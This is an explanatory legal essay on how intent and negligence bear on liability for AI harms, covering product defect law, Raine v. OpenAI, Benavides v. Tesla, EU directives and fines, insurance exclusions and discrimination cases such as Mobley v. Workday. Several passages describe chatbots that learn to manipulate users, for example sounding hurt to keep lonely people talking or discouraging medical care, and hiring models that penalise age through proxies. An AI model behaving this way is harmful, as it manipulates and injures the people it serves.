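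On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. The other, Serena Wilson, had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The commission did not find Morrison corrupt.

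These findings concern an intention to mislead colleagues and a watchdog, not an intention to harm the people who received the debt notices. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors. It judged that it had too little admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions that the investigation had obtained.

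## Product defects, punitive damages and fines

The strongest claim in the original Robodebt case did not depend on what any official knew. Similarly, under American product liability law, people injured by a product can win compensation by proving that it was defective, whatever its maker knew or wanted. The maker's state of mind matters when a jury decides whether to award punitive damages, when a regulator sets a fine and when an insurer decides whether to pay.

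### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if its maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings, which has the same test as a design defect but with a reasonable instruction or warning in place of the alternative design.

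A soft-drink bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect. If the maker chose glass so thin that any of its bottles may burst on a hot day, the bottles have a design defect. If a "keep cool" label would have prevented the injuries, the maker may also have failed to warn.

Only manufacturing defects carry strict liability in the full sense. Claims over design defects and inadequate warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so they resemble negligence claims, although the court examines the product more than the maker's conduct.

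Anyone suing over software may first have to persuade a court that it is a product, because the Restatement's definition centres on physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's death. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court in Florida let her design and warning claims proceed in May 2025 but left open whether the chatbot was a product, and the parties later settled. Bosman, Park and Robinson write in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI as a product.

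Product liability also covers injury and property damage but generally not purely financial loss, so the applicants the five hiring firms rejected could not use it. The chatbot trained to hold attention is a better test case, because some of its users became ill.

### A behaviour that nobody wanted

Suppose a chatbot learned in training to talk users out of seeing a doctor. The developer's written policy forbids this, and nobody at the company wanted it. Lawyers could classify the behaviour as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

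The argument for a manufacturing defect is that training is a production process, and it delivered a different behaviour from the one the developer specified. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court described a product with a manufacturing defect as one that differs from the maker's "intended result" or from other supposedly identical units. A chatbot that does what its maker's policy forbids differs from the intended result. On this view, the developer is liable even if it tested the model as carefully as Elm did.

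The second half of the *Barker* description supports the opposing view, that the defect is one of design. Every user gets the same weights, so there is no sound copy to compare with a faulty one. The developer also chose the data, the reward and the tests, and then decided to release the model, so it is natural to call the result of those choices the design.

The manufacturing argument also risks treating every design defect as a manufacturing defect. No ordinary manufacturer wants its customers to get hurt, and if that general wish counted as the intended design, every defective design would depart from it. The position of the Pinto's fuel tank was part of Ford's design, even though Ford did not want the tank to catch fire.

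A court could distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects by how specific the developer's requirements were. An engineer can test a model against the rule "Never advise a user to stop taking prescribed medicine" more easily than against a general aspiration like "Be helpful and harmless". Failing the specific rule therefore looks more like a manufacturing defect. But a developer could then reduce its liability by writing vaguer rules. Partly for this reason, design defect seems the better category for most learned behaviour. A corrupted file, or a server that gave some users an older set of weights by mistake, would be a clearer manufacturing defect.

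The classification changes what the plaintiff has to prove, as does the choice of state. California has two alternative tests for design defects.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove, besides injury | Role of the maker's care or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | What the intended design was, that the released model departed from it, and that the departure caused the injury | None |
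| Design defect (Restatement) | A foreseeable risk, a reasonable alternative that would have reduced it, and that omitting the alternative made the product unsafe and caused the injury | Indirect, through what was foreseeable and reasonable |
| Design defect (California, consumer expectations) | That the product was less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that this caused the injury | None |
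| Design defect (California, risk and benefit) | That the design caused the injury; the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks | Little |
| Failure to warn (California) | A risk that was known or knowable, no adequate warning, and that the lack of one caused the injury | What science could have revealed, whether or not the maker knew it |

An alternative design for a model might be a different reward, better training data or a separate filter that interrupts dangerous conversations. A plaintiff's expert can run the same conversations with and without the filter and compare the results, without interpreting the model's weights. Suppose the filter would cut serious injuries from 100 a year to 40, and the average injury costs $500,000. The filter would prevent $30 million of harm a year. If it costs $2 million to run and does $8 million of harm by cutting off people the chatbot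 was helping, omitting it is hard to defend. The two sides would probably argue most about the $8 million, because it is hard to count the people a conversation kept safe.

If all five firms had sold this chatbot with identical weights and warnings, courts would generally reach the same conclusion for each firm about whether it was defective. Ash's wish to do harm would not make the product more defective, and Birch's test result would be evidence of what anyone could have discovered. Whether liability should ignore such differences is a separate policy question.

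### When a jury can punish

In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code defines malice as either intent to injure the plaintiff or despicable conduct carried out with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. A company can meet the second definition even if it hoped nobody would get hurt. That definition is close to recklessness, but it also requires the conduct to be despicable.

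Section 3294 also allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent had the guilty state of mind, or authorized or ratified the conduct. California courts reserve the term "managing agent" for people with substantial discretion over corporate policy. If Cedar's manager ran one product launch and had no say in wider policy, the manager's recklessness could help an injured customer win compensation from Cedar but not punitive damages. This attribution rule is much closer to the old English identification doctrine than to the American federal rule for crimes.

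### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT running on the GPT-4o model. The family amended their claim in October, and *News Alert* (2025), a press summary evidently from their side, describes the change as one from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

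The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, adds allegations about OpenAI's written rules for the model. From July 2022, these rules required ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the model was to give users in distress space to feel heard and was not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged, and that executives knew the product's emotional pull would endanger minors.

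The word "intentional" can mislead here, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguard on purpose, but not that anyone wanted Adam to die. Its main claims are for design defect and failure to warn, each pleaded under both strict liability and negligence. None of them is for an intentional injury such as battery. The complaint bases its claim of malice on conscious disregard for the safety of minors. TIME likewise reported that the family's lawyers would have to prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which in criminal law is recklessness.

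The rule changes were deliberate, but they are consistent with more than one state of mind. The Model Spec passages that the complaint quotes also tell the model to offer crisis resources and encourage users to seek support, and the February version forbids it to encourage or enable self-harm. Staff might have thought that a flat refusal abandons a person in crisis. If they sincerely believed the new rule was safer, they did not consciously disregard the danger, even if they were badly wrong. An internal message about engagement figures would be evidence that they did disregard it.

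Whether several of the facts in Edelson PC's complaint show knowledge also depends on dates. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in OpenAI's tests with single prompts, but 73.5% in its tests with longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. Unless staff had seen similar results earlier, that figure is evidence of what a better test would have found, which points to negligence. Later that month OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The complaint leaves open whether the company learned this before the launch or in the months after it.

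OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the family alleges that no safeguard ended the conversations. These flags do not establish that any employee knew about Adam, let alone a managing agent. Proof that executives had seen the overall numbers of such flags and decided not to act would be stronger evidence.

The complaint does not allege a manufacturing defect, although it arguably could have. If OpenAI's own rules forbade the model to enable self-harm and it did so anyway, the model departed from its specification. The family instead argues that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". American plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, but a jury told that the product malfunctioned might be less willing to believe that the company chose a dangerous design. A manufacturing defect claim could therefore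 make compensation easier to win while weakening the case for punitive damages.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It attributed the death partly to misuse of the product and argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than a hundred times to seek help.

On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, still treats the company's legal responsibility as an open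 question.

State governments have brought similar cases. Florida sued in June 2026, the first state to do so, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Its Attorney General's complaint seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states rely partly on whistleblowers whose warnings should have made the company aware of the dangers. As with the engineer's email at Cedar, much depends on whether anyone in charge took in those warnings.

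OpenAI's knowledge of an individual user differs from its knowledge of a general risk. A woman has sued the company in federal court over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Even if that is true, the company might have known that some users would seek help with violence, much as the cigarette maker in Maryland knew about non-smokers in general.

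### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The case went to a federal jury in Miami. Before the trial, the judge dismissed a claim of manufacturing defect but allowed claims of design defect and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. Most of the alleged defects were choices people at Tesla had made about the system, so the jury could assess them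 without working out how a neural network had learned to recognize objects.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The jury could consistently find that Tesla bore a minority of the responsibility and also deserved punishment, because apportioning fault means judging how much each party contributed.

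In Florida, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence there means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard or indifference to life or safety. The maximum award also depends on the defendant's state of mind. It is normally three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. The multiple rises to four if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a senior person actually knew how dangerous the conduct was and how likely it was to injure someone. There is no cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the claimant and did so.

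The verdict is now before a federal appeals court. Ifeng, relaying the American site Electrek, reported in July 2026 that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one limit. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The limit would cap punitive damages at about $128 million if it applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, or at $387 million, well above the jury's $200 million, if it applies to the full $129 million. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who joined the request to reduce Tesla's punishment, is also accusing OpenAI's chief executive of recklessness in a case of his own.

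### A finding of malice

The clearest 2026 verdict of malice in software design came in March, in a social media case against Meta and YouTube. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that features designed to hold her attention had harmed her as a child. A Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

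The verdict shows that a jury can infer a company's state of mind from its design choices and what its staff knew about their effects. It doesn't establish that either company wanted to injure children, because conscious disregard is enough for malice in California. The case was the first of thousands of similar suits to go to trial, and Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* describes the preparations for the next two.

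A group of states had gone further in federal court, claiming that Meta intentionally designed its products to be addictive. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that the judge denied most of both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

### Europe's single test for defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies the same test to all defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. A recital in the directive's preamble adds that a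 manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

The American argument over manufacturing and design defects therefore matters much less in Europe. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but not that the maker was at fault. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so the rejected job applicants would need another law here too.

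Proving a defect in an opaque model could still be difficult, and the directive helps claimants in two ways. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
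- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. With them, a claimant can succeed without showing which weights produced a dangerous answer, but must still show that the answer probably caused the harm.

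Elm's best defence would be that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is objective, so Elm's own knowledge is irrelevant. Birch's successful test would probably defeat this defence. Member states may also remove it.

The directive does not provide for punitive damages. In the EU, regulators impose much of the punishment that companies face, and their decisions do depend on fault.

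### Fault in European fines

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, the regulator must consider the "intentional or negligent character" of the breach. European data protection authorities take "intentional" to involve both knowledge and wilfulness, and treat such breaches as more serious.

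In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice decided that data protection fines also require fault. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company about €14.5 million for storing tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A German court stopped the case because national law required the authority to attribute the breach to an identified person, and an appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

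The Court held that a regulator can fine a company directly, without identifying a guilty employee or proving that management knew, but only if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company is sufficiently at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realized that it was breaking the GDPR.

If the hiring firms' use of personal data broke the GDPR, the regulator would first have to distinguish Elm, which may have been blameless, from the other four. It could then treat Dogwood's violation as negligent and Ash's as intentional when it set the fines. Cedar could not avoid a fine by arguing that only a junior engineer understood the problem, though that argument might protect it from punitive damages in California.

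The EU's AI Act also lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors for deciding fines. The Court has good reason to read those words as it read them in the GDPR, though this would extend its ruling in *Deutsche Wohnen*. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, a separate article explicitly allows the European Commission to fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches.

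### Manipulation by objective or effect

The AI Act's ban on manipulation can cover a harmful system without proof that anyone wanted the harm. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

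The word "or" means that either the objective or the effect can meet the test. The company that rewarded its chatbot for minutes of conversation didn't have the objective of making users ill. But if the chatbot learned to sound hurt so that lonely people would stay, and they harmed themselves as a result, the effect could be enough. A recital confirms that the provider need not have intended significant harm.

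"Purposefully manipulative" seems to make intention relevant again, because a system may learn to sound hurt without anyone intending it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or from a reward that manipulation can earn, even if no human intended this. The guidelines don't bind courts, and a company could reasonably argue that this reading leaves "purposefully" without any meaning.

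Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Fault affects the amount. A regulator could prohibit the chatbot because of its effect, and impose a larger fine if the company had set the penalty for users' distress to zero than if it had missed the problem.

### Why insurers exclude intended harm

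Standard American liability policies for businesses exclude injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". California also has a statutory exclusion, section 533 of its Insurance Code, which relieves an insurer of paying for a customer's wilful act but not for the customer's negligence.

Insurers exclude intended harm because they set premiums on the assumption that customers want to avoid losses. Suppose a feature would earn a company $5 million and cause injuries costing $8 million. If the company must pay for the injuries itself, it loses $3 million by adding the feature. If insurance pays, the company gains $5 million, and the insurer's other customers bear the cost through higher premiums. Insurers call this moral hazard. They can limit moral hazard from carelessness with deductibles and safety conditions, but a customer who intends the harm can choose when the loss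 happens.

Courts have another reason to enforce the exclusion, since punishment loses much of its effect if somebody else pays. For the same reason, California and several other states do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. A California company that consciously disregarded a risk might therefore be insured for compensatory damages but not for punitive damages.

The word "expected" raises the same problem as the tort definition of intent when the harm is statistical. Carmakers know that some of their cars will be in fatal crashes. If that knowledge triggered the exclusion, liability insurance would be almost useless to them. An insurer has a better argument for applying the exclusion if the company could tell who the victims would be.

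The insurance exclusion for intentional harm also affects what plaintiffs try to prove. If a small developer has a $10 million policy and few other assets, a plaintiff who proves that the developer intended the harm may win a judgment that the insurer doesn't have to cover and the developer can't pay. The plaintiff's lawyer may do better to allege carelessness, even with evidence of intent. Court records may therefore understate how often harm was deliberate.

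Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts one can refuse a claim for such an injury without proving anything about the developer's state of mind.

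## Intentional discrimination and discriminatory effect

The older applicants whom the five hiring firms rejected have lost wages, which product liability law doesn't cover, so they would sue under discrimination law. In the United States, they could claim disparate treatment, which requires proof that the employer intended to discriminate, or disparate impact, which doesn't. An employer can defend against a disparate impact claim by giving a good enough business reason for the challenged practice.

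### "Because of", not "in spite of"

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the usual definition of discriminatory intent in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked qualified veterans above all other applicants for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had lost jobs to veterans with lower exam scores, argued that legislators must have intended the obvious harm to women. The Court disagreed, holding that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm.

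Under this test, knowing that a choice will disadvantage a group is not enough to show intent. Ash discriminated intentionally because it picked its archive in order to get a model that would screen out older people. Birch saw the same pattern in its own test and went ahead in spite of it, so it did not discriminate intentionally, even though a tort court can treat practical certainty of harm as intent. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts apply much the same distinction to employers under civil rights statutes.

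Foreseeable harm still counts as evidence of intent. The justices accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that someone wanted it, but called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". They did not draw it in Feeney's case because the legislature had another plausible aim, rewarding veterans, and the preference also put many men at a disadvantage.

Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. An employer who turns away people over fifty because they cost more to insure is treating them differently because of their age, even if the concern about cost is sincere. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had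 submitted two applications that differed only in the date of birth, and the company offered an interview for the one with the more recent date. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

Most plaintiffs have no written rule to point to. They usually proceed by the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The plaintiff shows that they belong to a protected group, that they were qualified, and that the employer rejected them in circumstances suggesting discrimination.
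2. The employer states a legitimate reason.
3. The plaintiff proves that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

At the second step, an employer that uses a model can easily answer that the applicant got a low score, which is probably true. The plaintiff then has to prove that the employer chose or kept the scoring system in order to exclude people like them.

*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists circumstantial evidence that can help prove discriminatory intent. A suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court told judges to look at the effect of a decision, its historical background, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and records such as minutes and reports. The developer lost, largely because the village had followed its normal procedure and a long-standing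 zoning policy.

These factors apply well to AI because most of them concern people rather than model weights. Ash's pilot report is a record of the decision. If Ash normally had an outside expert check new hiring software but skipped the check this time, it departed from its usual procedure. Cedar's cancelled test might look like a departure too, but a manager could plausibly have cancelled it because they were in a hurry. Even conscious disregard of the risk would not meet the *Feeney* standard.

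### Liability for effects

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that doesn't depend on intent. The company had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It began requiring recruits to its other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma on the day in 1965 that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. The justices accepted the lower courts' finding that the company hadn't intended to discriminate, but ruled against it because neither requirement had been shown to relate to doing the jobs well. They wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

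Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The plaintiff must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less discriminatory effect.

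In age cases the employer has an easier defence, because it need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The five hiring firms might struggle even to prove this, because their archive shows whom recruiters chose rather than who did the job well.

Proof of intent can increase the money a plaintiff recovers. A Title VII plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can recover lost pay and get a court order against the practice. Punitive damages and compensation for distress are available only for intentional discrimination. In age cases, the award of lost pay doubles if the employer knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

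### A worked example

Suppose one of the five firms receives 1,000 applications.

| Age of applicants | Number | Invited to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates is 18/30, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The agencies wrote it for race, sex and ethnicity, but the arithmetic is the same for age. The firm would have needed to invite 96 older applicants to reach 0.8, and 120 to invite both groups at the same rate.

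Chance is an unlikely explanation. If age made no difference, the gap between two groups of this size would have a standard error of

√[0.252 × 0.748 × (1/600 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.028

where 0.252 is the overall selection rate. The actual gap of 0.12 is about 4.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly once in 50,000 times.

The four-fifths rule is crude on its own. A small firm that invites nine of 30 younger applicants and four of 20 older ones fails with a ratio of 0.67, but two more invitations to older applicants would have closed the gap. A firm that accepts 90% of younger and 80% of older applicants passes with a ratio of 0.89, although it rejects older applicants at twice the rate.

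The ratio is even weaker evidence of intent. All five firms run the same model, so they would all get 0.6 from these applications, whatever they intended. The significance test rules out chance, but the disparity could still be an unintended result of training.

Courts rarely infer intent from numbers alone, and do so only when the pattern is almost impossible to explain otherwise. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused about 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries while granting it to all but one of about 80 others.

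### Proxies and masking

Few employers would now give a hiring model applicants' ages, but other variables can stand in for age. A variable that stands in for another is called a proxy.

Suppose that past recruiters scored each applicant as *y* = *s* − *δa*, where *s* is skill, *a* is age and *δ* is the penalty for each year. A firm deletes age from the archive but keeps *g*, the number of years since graduation. Most people in the archive graduated at about 22, so *a* ≈ *g* + 22, and therefore

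*y* ≈ *s* − *δg* − 22*δ*

The last term is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A model trained to reproduce the recruiters' scores will therefore learn the same penalty per year and attach it to graduation date. If the firm deletes that too, the model can still apply part of the penalty through length of career or a mention of obsolete software. This is how the correlation gets into a model by accident.

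Someone who wanted the penalty could use the same arithmetic to produce it. They could keep graduation date and call it a measure of up-to-date training. They could train the model to predict who will stay for thirty years or, like Ash, choose an archive they knew to be biased. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call the deliberate use of such methods masking, though they expected unintentional discrimination to be more common. Each of these choices also has an innocent version, since training may go out of date and employers may really want people to stay.

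An analyst can test part of the cover story by putting age back into the data and retraining the model. If the penalty on graduation date disappears entirely, as it would in the example above, the variable was only a proxy for age. If some of the penalty remains, recency may matter in its own right. The test can show that a variable works as a proxy, but not that anyone chose it for that reason.

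Under American law, liability for disparate treatment depends on the reason for the decision. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that acting on an employee's years of service is not in itself age discrimination, even though older employees tend to have served longer. It would be age discrimination if the employer had used pension status as a stand-in for age, on the assumption that the two were linked.

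### Direct discrimination in Europe

In European law, direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably on a protected ground, and the claimant need not prove an intention to discriminate.

In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people past state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay 75p while his wife got in free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that the policy was direct sex discrimination because he would have got in free if he had been a woman. Under the test in *Feeney*, the council would almost certainly have won.

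Pension age was an exact marker of sex for people between 60 and 65. Graduation date tracks age only loosely, so a European court would probably treat the hiring model as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. An employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that courts shouldn't assume every biased model discriminates indirectly, because some will have learned a criterion that can't be separated from the protected trait.

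Using a loose proxy can still be direct discrimination if the reason for using it is connected with a protected characteristic. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at eye level elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Ash would therefore be liable for direct discrimination, although EU law, unusually, sometimes lets employers justify direct discrimination based on age. A European court can decide a case about an exact proxy by looking only at what the system does, but it may have to examine motives if the proxy is loose.

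### Easier to detect, with good records

Motives were hard to prove long before AI. Human recruiters may lie about their reasons, and psychologists have found that people often don't know their own. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. Anyone with access to a model can rerun its decision with one detail of the applicant changed, which is impossible with a human recruiter. The iTutorGroup applicant did this with a date of birth.

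"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" separates two programs that people tend to confuse. The screener scores each applicant, while the trainer uses past data to produce the screener. The trainer depends on choices that people had to make explicitly: the outcome to predict, the inputs to allow and the examples to learn from. An investigator can change each choice in turn and see how much of the gap between groups it accounts for. The rest of the gap may come from differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

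Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on firms storing the training data and every other component of the system, and making them available for examination and experiment. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also suggest that regulators who supervise the human choices well could let models use protected traits in some cases. For example, if teachers write weaker references for Black students than those students deserve, only a model that knows an applicant's race can learn to correct for it.

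This method is good at showing how a disparity arose. Applied to the five firms, it would trace most of the age gap to the archive, but not show why each firm chose it. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking whether a choice was reasonable, which is closer to a test of negligence than of intent. Still, a plaintiff's lawyer who knows which choice caused the gap can request the emails of the people who made it.

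### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on hiring software has tested both the law and those conditions. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

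In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin first decided whether laws written for employers could apply to a software vendor. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent because employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent if an employer used its spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date, because the spreadsheet would not be involved in deciding whom to hire.

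Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin reasoned that if vendors were also immune, it appeared that nobody would be liable for a deliberate scheme.

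Lin nevertheless dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race and age from his CV, which showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. But he had alleged no specific facts suggesting that Workday wanted to exclude people like him. He argued that the company knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, and Lin replied that awareness is not enough, citing appeal court decisions that follow the logic of *Feeney*. Mobley may ask to revive the claim if the evidence Workday must hand over reveals intent.

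The disparate impact claims survived on largely the same facts. A hundred rejections across many industries, some of them in the middle of the night, made it plausible that one automated practice was rejecting the plaintiff for reasons other than his qualifications. At that stage he didn't need to explain why Workday's tools behaved as they did.

Evidence of Workday's state of mind has been hard to get. The company has tested its tools for bias, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it could keep the test data secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was to obtain legal advice. The judge did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, which it hires using the same tools, so the reports could show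 what it knew about possible disparities. Such knowledge would not by itself revive the intent claim, but it might help the plaintiffs prove that any violation of age discrimination law was wilful.

The effects have been hard to measure too. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to demand its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs could not get the data through Workday. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company now argues that the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages and that their expert therefore didn't analyse age. The software could in principle be tested thoroughly, but the people suing over it lack the records, which is close to the situation Kleinberg and colleagues warned about.

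The main rulings since then have kept the effect claims alive:

- In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join his age claim. More than 15,000 have.
- On 6 March 2026 she held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can sue over disparate impact by age, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have decided the opposite.
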